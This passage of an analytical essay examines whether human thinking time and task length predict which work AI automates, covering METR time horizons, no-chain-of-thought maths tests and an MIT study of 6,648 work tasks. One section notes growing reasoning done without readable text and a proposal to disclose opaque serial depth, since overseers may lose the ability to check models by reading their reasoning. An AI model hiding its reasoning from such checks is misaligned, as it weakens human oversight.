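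Customers can now choose how much reasoning OpenAI's reasoning models do, using an effort setting that runs from none to maximum, and OpenAI bills the reasoning as output. *Exstill* also cites a finding that extra reasoning, used well, lets a small model beat a model fourteen times its size on problems the small one can partly solve.

### Response times and reasoning length

Human thinking time might still predict which questions models reason about longest. De Varda and colleagues tested this in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) by comparing people's response times with the number of reasoning tokens a model wrote on seven kinds of task, from arithmetic to logic puzzles. The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

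A model might write more on some problems only because it has learned that their logical form calls for a long answer, without searching any harder. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to rule this out with questions whose form doesn't indicate how hard they are. Each of 160 questions described the beginning and end of a short story and offered two explanations of what happened in between. The 120 participants answered 40 questions each, at no more than about 14 seconds a question.

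Longer questions take longer to read, so Arthur first removed the effect of question length. Response time and reasoning tokens then had a correlation of 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models, so reasoning length accounted for 5% to 30% of the variation in human response times. DeepSeek-V3, a model without special training in reasoning, reached 0.20 when asked to think step by step, which was not reliably different from the result for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. This suggests a modest link that may depend little on reasoning training.

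People and models also found the same questions hard. Participants got 82.5% right on the questions DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing, on those it got wrong.

*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* cautions that a correlation like this doesn't mean people and models think the same way. It also doesn't mean that longer reasoning produces better answers, since a long attempt at a question has often gone wrong. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models wrote more on harder questions, but that among several attempts at the same question, the shorter ones did better.

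These studies suggest that thinking time matters less for predicting automation than the one-second rule implied. A model tends to use more tokens on questions that take people longer, but it may still answer them.

### Answers without written steps

A weaker version of the rule would still hold if models needed written reasoning for anything that takes a person more than a second. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, tested this in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025) by making models answer mathematics problems immediately, with no written working. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved half of the problems that would take a person about 3.5 minutes, and the human time at which models solved half of the problems had been doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 also estimated the human times, based on how long the median entrant in a US mathematics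 competition would need. The 3.5-minute figure could therefore be well off, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of 200 for the true figure to be one second.

This is hard to reconcile with the step-counting argument. At 100 steps a second, 3.5 minutes is 21,000 steps. Large language models with published designs have roughly 60 to 130 layers, so by that argument they should match about a second of human thought.

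The most likely explanation is that human time gives only an upper limit on the steps a problem needs. People spend much of that time recalling a formula, copying numbers and checking for mistakes, and a model that has learned the formula and a few hundred related problems can skip most of that. Greenblatt argues more generally that language models make up for limited reasoning ability with very broad knowledge and strong rules of thumb for particular subjects.

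Models can also do more work in parallel. In an earlier post by Greenblatt, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition problems rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included meaningless filler, such as a run of numbers, before the answer. The filler gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, though it holds no intermediate results and adds no layers. Models released before 2024 did not benefit from it.

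The amount of reasoning that models can do without writing it down seems to have jumped in September 2026. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to solve hard competition problems this way, while earlier models managed basic word problems, but worries that Astra may have seen some of the test problems in training. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi hop reasoning* describes a less formal test on questions where each step depends on the previous answer, such as finding the birth year of a given book's author and then who was king that year. Astra did far better than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no reasoning in its output and none recorded in OpenAI's usage count. It still failed some of the harder chains, and the post calls the questions very unrealistic.

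Greenblatt guesses that Astra's design allows more steps in sequence, though an ordinary increase in scale could also explain the jump. A looped transformer is one way to get more steps, because it runs the same layers several times before producing a token. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, looped transformers*, treats reports that Astra works this way as rumour. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes that companies disclose the length of the longest run of sequential steps a model can do without passing through readable text. Greenblatt expects that if that number keeps growing, people will no longer be able to check models by reading their reasoning.

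### Why one second stopped being the limit

Ng's rule suited the systems of 2016, most of which answered in a single pass and learned one task at a time from labelled examples. It correctly identified recognition as work they could do. It also correctly implied that transcription, which takes a long time but consists of quick judgements, would be automated before writing. The rule was too optimistic about some tasks, such as driving, because they require many decisions and high reliability.

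One second of human thought was a limit only while systems could take just a small, fixed number of steps. Search removed that restriction for Go, and written reasoning removed it for most work that people do in words and symbols. A problem that takes a person an hour of thought now differs from one that takes a minute mainly in needing more computing. The fourth premise, that training can find a way to do the task at all, must still hold, and a person's thinking time is of very little use in predicting whether it does.

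## Task length in software work

A programmer can spend eight hours on a change without thinking for more than a few minutes before any one decision, so task length distinguishes that change from a ten-minute fix much better than thinking time does. Researchers have studied the effect of task length most thoroughly in software, and nearly all the evidence comes from METR or from reanalyses of its data.

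### How METR measures a time horizon

METR estimates a model's time horizon in four steps:

1. It pays skilled software engineers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the task counts as one hour long.
2. It gives the AI model tools and has it attempt each task several times. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Where the score is a matter of degree, METR sets the pass mark at roughly human performance.
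3. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's chance of success against the logarithm of task length.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The formula in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, written with logarithms to base 2, is:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the task length and $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope, $\beta$, sets how fast the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. With a slope of 0.6, each doubling of task length cuts the odds by 45%.

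For a model with a horizon of 100 minutes and a slope of 0.6, a 25-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−1.2), or about 77%. A 400-minute task is two doublings longer, and the chance is about 23%. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of 20 minutes and a 99% horizon of 30 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

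The slope also determines how well task length predicts which of two tasks a model will complete. Suppose a model tries two tasks and succeeds at only one. With a slope of 0.6 and independent attempts, it will be the shorter task 92% of the time if the other is 16 times as long, but only 65% of the time if the other is twice as long.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the length of time a model can work unattended. METR notes that models usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

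### From two seconds to a working week

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks from three sets. The shortest were 66 single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four files. Another 97 tasks ranged from a minute to 30 hours. They included fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data between two formats, which takes 56 minutes. The last seven were eight-hour problems in machine learning research. METR collected more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total, and estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human timing.

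Across METR's tasks, length explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' average success rate. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, the longer of two tasks would be harder for AI about 85% of the time. The figure for the mixed benchmarks in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* is only about 64%, though METR's tasks also varied enormously in length, with the longest about 100,000 times as long as the shortest.

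METR then plotted each model's horizon against its release date. Between 2019 and early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at nearly the same rate.

By early 2026 the best models were solving most of the tasks, which made their horizons hard to measure precisely. The introduction to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the paper's authors, gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes. A commenter on the blog post *How to game the METR plot* complained that the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) had by then more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, but even the larger set was too easy to measure the next model precisely, and the interval for Opus 4.6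 was 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR updated its time horizon measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the old set, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

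| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | AXRP |
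| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | *I underestimated AI capabilities again* |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

The latest figures are at least consistent with each other. Doubling every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February gives about 46 hours by September, close to a 40-hour week. But the human times for the longest tasks are estimates, so the one-week figure is rougher than the 110 minutes for o3.

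Horizons that double every seven months grow a little over threefold a year, while those that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold. Forecasters have already underestimated this change. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a year-end horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. By March she was calling her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. By the 2025 paper's extrapolation, horizons would pass a working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the current rate continues, they would do so in spring 2027, though it may no longer be possible to measure them.

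### A constant risk of failure

METR's own explanation for the effect of length, in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is that AI agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. The philosopher Toby Ord turned this idea into a simple model in 2025. Suppose that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, where a minute means the amount a person would get through in that time. Its chance of finishing then halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, just as a radioactive substance decays by half in each half-life. The half-life is the 50% time horizon:

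$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

This model has no slope to fit, so it makes definite predictions. For a horizon of 100 minutes they compare with METR's curve as follows:

| Task length | METR's curve, slope 0.6 | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 100 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 400 minutes | 23% | 6% |
| 1,600 minutes | 8% | less than 0.01% |

If the risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task, long tasks are close to impossible until that risk falls, but a small reduction can make a large difference. An agent with a 1% chance of ruining the task at each of 100 steps finishes 37% of the time. If it learns to notice and repair nine in ten of those mistakes, it finishes 90% of the time.

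There is some evidence that models have become less likely to repeat actions that don't work. METR's researchers reviewed 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and found that the model had kept repeating a failed action in 12 of them. The same was true of only 2 of 32 failures by o1, released a year later. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, though the tasks it failed were also harder.

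The constant-risk model fits METR's data less well. It implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR found it to be between a quarter and a sixth. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than constant risk predicts. METR's figures aren't conclusive, because a curve with only two parameters doesn't estimate the two horizons separately. METR points out that an AI model can even get a lower 80% horizon by doing better on very long tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that, on a set of mathematical programming puzzles, exponential decay and METR's curve ranked AI models in much the same order and gave similar horizons.

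Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. If failure were a matter of bad luck at some step, six attempts at such a task would all end the same way less than 10% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. All of a system's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if attempts were independent.

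Much of the risk therefore depends on the particular task, and an AI that lacks a necessary skill will fail however often it tries. Ord's model could allow for this by giving each task its own level of risk. Averaging over safe and risky tasks would also produce the more gradual decline that METR observed. But length would then be only one factor in the risk, and two tasks of equal length may be automated years apart.

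A curve that compares short tasks with long ones also doesn't show how risk changes during a single task, unless the first hour of an eight-hour task is much like a one-hour task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) treats that similarity as an open empirical question. The first hour of a long project may be unusually risky, since a bad design chosen then can ruin everything built on it.

### Long projects made of short ones

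Many long projects divide into short ones. If a month of work consists of 160 separate one-hour jobs, an AI that can do the one-hour jobs may be able to do the whole project, and the extra length adds little difficulty. The constant-risk model gives an AI with a horizon of a few hours almost no chance of finishing a month-long project, so it may underestimate what AI can do on projects that divide this way.

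Under METR's definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. Most large software projects fall between these two examples.

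Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes AI agents that have written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into processor instructions) and converted a large game to run on a different system. Each project would take one person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons would have suggested. All the projects had very detailed specifications, and the compiler in particular could be tested on many existing programs.

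Dividing a project into parts reduces the risk of failure only if each part is checked before the next begins. Without checks, an agent that succeeds at each of 40 one-hour parts 90% of the time will get all 40 right only about 1.5% of the time. If a test catches every bad part and the agent gets up to three tries at each, its chance of getting all 40 right rises to 96%.

This calculation assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first, but evidence from repeated attempts suggests that it often isn't. An agent that fails at a part once may fail at it every time, and then the project stops unless a person or a different model takes over. Someone also has to decide where to divide the project and make sure that the finished parts work together. If planning the structure takes an expert three days and can't be divided further, the project contains at least one three-day task.

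Task length predicts the order of automation better if it refers to the longest part of a project that nobody can usefully divide, rather than to the whole project. On that measure, AI might automate a three-month conversion of old code before a three-day hunt for an intermittent fault, because the conversion consists of thousands of small changes with tests. However, this length is harder to measure than that of a whole project, because people may disagree about where the project divides.

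### How much the human times can be trusted

Every time horizon depends on how long people took to complete the tasks, and those times are uncertain. In the 2025 paper, 286 of the 558 human attempts at the two sets of longer tasks succeeded, and METR calculates task length from the successes alone. A task that most people fail and one person finishes quickly can therefore look shorter than it is.

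In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The people METR timed also varied widely in speed. If METR's times were consistently too high or too low by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

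The trend is more stable than the horizons because an error that changes all task times by the same factor cancels out. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. An error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed stronger people on its harder tasks. If it did, its times for the long tasks are too short, recent models' horizons should be longer, and the true doubling time is shorter than METR's estimate.

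METR may have run into this kind of error when it applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from real open-source projects. The time horizon on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks. The benchmark's time estimates may have been too low for the easy problems, which would exaggerate the difference in length between easy and hard problems and make progress look faster.

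Statistical choices also affect the estimated horizons, and they do so more as models approach the limit of the test. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on those for older ones.

### The stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating each task's difficulty largely from which AI systems solved it. They found that the assumption holds fairly well except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises with length.

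Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested the curves on tasks left out of the fitting, and those with the flat stretch predicted better than METR's type of curve on all 12 measures. The correction matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mostly from the GPT-4 era. The old and new curves are almost the same for the strongest models, so the horizons estimated for recent models barely change.

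The flat stretch limits how well task length can predict AI success in everyday work, since so much of that work comes in pieces of 2 to 30 minutes. Length may be an even weaker predictor outside software, where some studies have found almost no relationship between it and AI success.

METR's published horizons match a general ability score for each AI system almost perfectly, and more closely than they match Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a very good record of how fast AI has improved at these tasks, even where it converts that improvement into minutes incorrectly.

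Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relationship may change again beyond 30 hours, the longest task in their data. If very long projects mostly divide into short ones, difficulty should level off, and AI would quickly move from week-long to year-long projects. If coordinating a large project becomes the main obstacle, difficulty should rise more steeply.

### Messiness and ordinary work

Each point on METR's 16-point messiness scale, which covers features such as novelty and changing surroundings, lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points at a given task length. For a model with a slope of 0.6, doubling the length of a task near the model's horizon lowers the success rate by about 15 points. One point of messiness therefore lowers success about as much as making the task one and a half times as long.

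Messiness lowered AI models' success rates, but the models improved at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks, and METR found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. If each point of messiness still lowers success as much as it did in 2025, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months makes up for one point in about two months. Even eight points, the highest score of any task in the set, would mean a delay of about 15 months. These estimates can't safely be extended to much messier work, such as designing an AI evaluation, which the models in METR's November update still did badly.

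METR scores the tasks with a program that checks the result, but an employer also cares whether the code is readable, documented and fit to use. In later work, METR found that AI agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole.

Figures from AI companies show that models can do much worse at ordinary work than tests predict. With a horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.6, a model should succeed at a six-hour task 84% of the time. OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its researchers gave them in October 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success. The horizons Naam derives by extrapolating METR's trend are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's, and he finds the gap is growing.

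Naam's ratios probably exaggerate the difference, because 80% horizons are very sensitive to the slope. Real assignments vary more than test tasks, so length should predict success less well, which would lower the slope. Halving the slope from 0.6 to 0.3 makes the 80% horizon five times shorter even if the 50% horizon doesn't change.

Familiarity with the project could explain much of the rest. Outside engineers took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff on changes to METR's own code, and the AI agents' results fitted the outsiders' times. If OpenAI's figures refer to the time its own staff would need, a six-hour task might take an outsider 30 to 108 hours. METR's formula would then predict a success rate of 30% to 56%, which includes the 35% OpenAI reported.

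## Task length outside software

A time horizon measured on one kind of task may be a poor guide to horizons on others. Epoch AI gives the example of chess programs in the early 1990s, which would have had horizons of hours or days by a rough version of METR's method but could do little besides play chess. Before using task length to predict the order of automation in general, we need to know how horizons differ between fields, and whether longer tasks are harder for AI in all of them.

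### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

In July 2025, METR compared horizons on nine existing benchmarks and some driving data. On tests of software, contest mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. On tests of computer use, where a model operates websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast, so computer use was roughly two years behind.

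At that time a model might have written a program that takes a person an hour but failed at a three-minute job of changing settings in a menu. One reason was inaccurate mouse clicks, which OSWorld, a paper introducing a computer-use test, found in 75% of failures. But models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying code instead of looking at the screen.

The figure for OSWorld depends on an assumed slope, meaning how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR couldn't calculate the slope because it had only overall scores, so it used the one from its own software tasks. Epoch AI puts the median OSWorld task at 112 seconds for a person and the best AI score at the time at 42.5%. If every task took 112 seconds, METR's slope would give a horizon of 79 seconds, while a slope one-sixth as steep would give 14 seconds. Once the score reached 70%, METR's slope would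 give 5 minutes and the shallower one 11 hours.

The software half of the comparison is out of date. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found that all eight later frontier models it examined had longer software horizons than the earlier trend predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey from November, still relies on METR's 2025 ratio for computer use, so the current size of the gap is uncertain.

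*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor test of computer use with longer tasks, compared difficulty for people with difficulty for AI agents. Agents struggled with 76% of the tasks that were hard for people, 57% of the medium ones and 44% of the easy ones. Human effort therefore has some predictive value, but agents still struggled with many easy tasks because they had trouble reading the screen and working the controls. Human time was more closely related to the number of steps agents took than to whether they succeeded. As with reasoning models, human effort seems to be a better predictor of how much work an AI does on a task than of whether it gets the task right.

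### Video length and the price of a job

Timing people is expensive. METR examined two substitute measures of effort that are easier to look up, and neither worked well.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its score would stay above 50% until the videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. Most of a long video may be irrelevant to the question, so METR also tried a benchmark that records how much of the footage a viewer needs. The success rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell by only about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, and the data were consistent with no decline.

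METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video. People can also skip through a video, so they need much less time than it lasts. Video length is a poor measure of human effort, so its failure as a predictor is little evidence about task length itself.

The other substitute was the price of a job. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, price had no significant relationship with whether OpenAI's o1 could do the job. This surprised METR, because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as its own tasks.

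Money may work better as a measure if it reflects the cost of the labour. In July 2026 METR proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would make equal progress on a problem. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model faster, where each 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents it tested had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000, and above those budgets people made more progress for the same money. The measure counts partial progress and includes the cost of experiments, but it needs a problem with a numerical score that improves fairly smoothly, which rules out most office work.

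*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critical essay, objects that time isn't a general measure of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. The essay concedes that a measure can be useful without capturing what makes tasks hard, as long as it correlates with difficulty. Researchers can test whether time and difficulty are correlated in ordinary work.

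### A test on 6,648 work tasks

The broadest test so far is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT FutureTech research group. The researchers started with the 18,786 tasks in the O*NET database and used GPT-4 to pick out the 11,768 where a language model might save a worker at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, each about 150 words long and containing all the necessary information. One five-minute example is to produce three restaurant bills with different taxes on food and alcohol, and a week-long one is to produce a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturing firm.

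The July 2026 results cover 6,648 of these tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Five models answered each example in no more than 700 words. The raters had at least six months' experience in the occupation and were not told that AI had written the answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 and estimated how long the task would take a person. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. After strict quality checks, the team discarded about 43% of the data first collected and gathered replacements until it had 60,845 ratings.

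The raters judged 60% of the answers usable without edits. They considered 49.7% of the answers at least as good as an average worker's, including 27% that they considered better. The median task took a person 2.75 hours, and tasks ranged from less than a minute to more than a week.

Success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer. Answers were usable 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Each tenfold increase in task length multiplied the odds by 0.76 (a drop of 0.27 in their natural logarithm), so a task ten times as long had odds of about 1.15 to 1, or a success rate of 53%.

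With a slope this flat, task length barely helps predict which of two tasks an AI will complete. If a model succeeds at only one of two tasks, that task will be the shorter one 52% of the time when the other is twice as long, and 58% when it is 16 times as long. On METR's software tasks, the corresponding figures are 65% and 92%.

Newer models improved on short and long tasks by about the same amount, a pattern Mertens and colleagues call a rising tide. In the alternative, which they call crashing waves, AI quickly goes from failing to succeeding at tasks of one length, then at slightly longer ones. A rule that AI automates quick tasks first requires something like crashing waves, because in a rising tide there are few task lengths that AI has either clearly mastered or clearly not mastered.

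#### Job families where length made no detectable difference

Mertens and colleagues divide occupations into 22 job families. In 11 of them, success fell detectably as tasks got longer, with slopes from 0.14 in office and administrative support to 0.39 in personal care and service. In the other 11, they could not distinguish the slope from zero. A negative slope in this table means that success rose slightly with task length, and the margins are approximate 95% intervals.

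| Job family | Ratings | Usable unedited | Slope per tenfold increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 5,235 | 64.9% | 0.06 ± 0.14 |
| Production | 1,425 | 67.9% | 0.03 ± 0.27 |
| Food preparation and serving | 1,275 | 64.8% | 0.01 ± 0.24 |
| Transportation and material moving | 1,110 | 66.0% | 0.10 ± 0.27 |
| Healthcare support | 1,060 | 68.0% | −0.05 ± 0.35 |
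| Protective service | 925 | 64.9% | 0.15 ± 0.24 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 920 | 69.0% | −0.06 ± 0.37 |
| Construction and extraction | 665 | 68.4% | 0.04 ± 0.35 |
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | −0.07 ± 0.39 |
| Building and grounds cleaning | 355 | 66.8% | −0.07 ± 0.49 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 175 | 68.0% | −0.21 ± 0.84 |

Most of these families have too few ratings to show that length doesn't matter. Legal work, for instance, could have the same slope as the whole sample. Healthcare practitioners are the clearest exception, since their large sample rules out a slope as steep as 0.27. The results for food preparation and serving barely rule it out. The ratings cover only the written side of each job, so the farming result reflects tasks such as record-keeping and planning rather than harvesting.

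### The slopes in the same units

METR reports its slope per doubling of task length, while Mertens and colleagues report theirs per tenfold increase, so the published numbers can't be compared directly. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so METR's typical slope of 0.6 per doubling is about 2.0 per tenfold increase.

Mertens and colleagues also fitted their own formula to METR's data and got a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase in task length. The table converts all three slopes and shows how a 60% success rate changes when a task becomes ten times as long.

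| Data | Slope per doubling | Slope per tenfold increase | Success rate falls from 60% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work tasks, all models together (Mertens and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.27 | 53% |
| METR's tasks, re-estimated by Mertens and colleagues | 0.33 | 1.08 | 34% |
| METR's tasks, one model at a time (METR) | 0.6 | 2.0 | 17% |

Epoch AI's figures support the steepest of these slopes. Epoch notes that raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts METR's horizon about fourfold, which implies a slope of about 2.3 per tenfold increase in task length.

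The two slopes from METR's data probably differ because one comes from fitting a single curve to very unequal models. Consider two hypothetical models with horizons of 1 minute and 100 minutes, both with a slope of 2.0. They would succeed on 12% and 88% of ten-minute tasks, an average of 50%, and on 2% and 50% of 100-minute tasks, an average of 26%. The slope calculated from those averages is about 1.05, shallower than either model's. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* notes that demographers have long known how averaging over unlike groups can distort a curve.

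Pooling doesn't explain the flat slope in the MIT study, though. Mertens and colleagues also fitted each model separately, and with few exceptions the curves were no steeper. The fairest comparison is therefore with METR's single-model slope of 2.0, which is about seven times as steep. Allowing for differences between occupations made the MIT slope even flatter, at 0.17.

The figure for the work tasks in the MIT study is 0.08 per doubling, far below METR's cut-off of 0.25 for including a benchmark in its cross-domain comparison.

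### Why length matters less in the MIT study

Workers in the MIT study estimated task times, whereas METR mostly measured them. Random errors in task times make a slope look flatter than it is. In a simulation by Mertens and colleagues, the median error had to reach a factor of 5.5 before a true slope of 1.08 looked like 0.27. Half of all one-hour tasks would then have estimates above 5.5 hours or below 11 minutes, which seems too inaccurate for people who know the job. A true slope of 2.0 would require even larger errors. Smaller errors have probably still flattened the slope somewhat.

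METR's data include tasks that take only seconds. AI nearly always gets these right, and O*NET has few of them. But when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks, the slope fell only from 1.08 to 0.99.

The 700-word limit can't easily explain the difference either. If it hurt performance on long tasks more than on short ones, it would make the slope steeper. Also, 84% of the answers were under 600 words.

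Self-contained prompts are a more plausible explanation. Someone designing a leadership programme would spend much of the week finding out the budget, the staff turnover and what the managers want. The prompt gives the AI these facts in one paragraph, so a week of human work may become a much shorter task for the AI. Epoch AI describes the same problem with email. AI can write a good message in seconds, but it often doesn't know the user's schedule or what two people agreed in a meeting. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out work that depends on opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people. They can't measure how much self-contained prompts flatten the slope, because every task in the study had one.

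Grading may also affect the slope. METR's grading programs fail any attempt that misses the required result, while a human rater may accept an answer with minor flaws. Careless ratings would flatten the slope too, but about three-quarters of all ratings would have to be unrelated to quality to reduce it from 1.08 to 0.27. The slope was almost identical for raters who passed every attention check and those who failed one.

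A bigger worry is that raters may miss more mistakes in longer work. A waiter can check a restaurant bill in a minute, but nobody can tell from a 700-word plan whether a nine-month training programme will work. If raters missed more in long tasks, the true slope is steeper than 0.27. Requiring a superior rating doesn't remove the problem, since a rater who can't spot a flaw may call the answer superior. The slope for superior answers was slightly flatter, at 0.21.

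Mertens and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the work itself differs. In their model, a task fails at the first fatal mistake in a chain of dependent steps, and the slope is steep if longer tasks have much longer chains. Debugging a program involves such a chain because each step builds on the last. A business plan with twice as many sections may take twice as long to write, but one weak section doesn't ruin the others. METR gives a similar explanation for video questions.

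In the MIT study, the slope for computer occupations was 0.29, barely above the overall figure. It should be much steeper if the field of work were the main cause. This suggests that the form of the task matters more than the field, although it isn't a clean test because some tasks in these occupations involve training colleagues or planning rather than programming. Task length probably predicts failure best when an AI has to gather information and carry out many dependent steps, and worst when someone has already assembled the facts and needs a single written answer.

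### Why horizons can double quickly while success improves slowly

According to Mertens and colleagues, the task length at which frontier models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This is a shorter doubling time than in software, mostly because success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so a small improvement in success rate produces a large increase in task length.

For frontier models, the slope was 0.308 per tenfold increase in length. A doubling is 0.301 of a tenfold increase on the logarithmic scale, so it lowers the log-odds by 0.301 × 0.308, or about 0.093. Models released a year later had log-odds 0.411 higher on the same task. The time needed to make up for a doubling in length is therefore:

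$$\frac{0.301 \times 0.308}{0.411} \approx 0.226 \text{ years} \approx 2.7 \text{ months}$$

Failure rates fell much more slowly, taking 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. For example, going from 60% to 80% success halves the failure rate and requires the log-odds to rise by 0.98, which takes 2.4 years at this pace. With a slope as steep as in METR's single-model results, the same yearly improvement would double the horizon only every 17 or 18 months. With a slope near zero, even a tiny improvement would double it almost at once.

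Comparing doubling times can therefore put two fields in the wrong order. METR's software horizons may have been doubling about every four months from 2024, compared with every 2.7 months for the MIT study's work tasks. But with METR's slope, a four-month doubling time means the odds of success on a given software task grew about sixfold a year, while the odds on a given task in the MIT study grew 1.5-fold.

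For this reason Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success rates. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, frontier models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, success rates on most of the tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030, though they treat this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. At 80% reliability, the models' horizon never exceeded about five minutes during the study.

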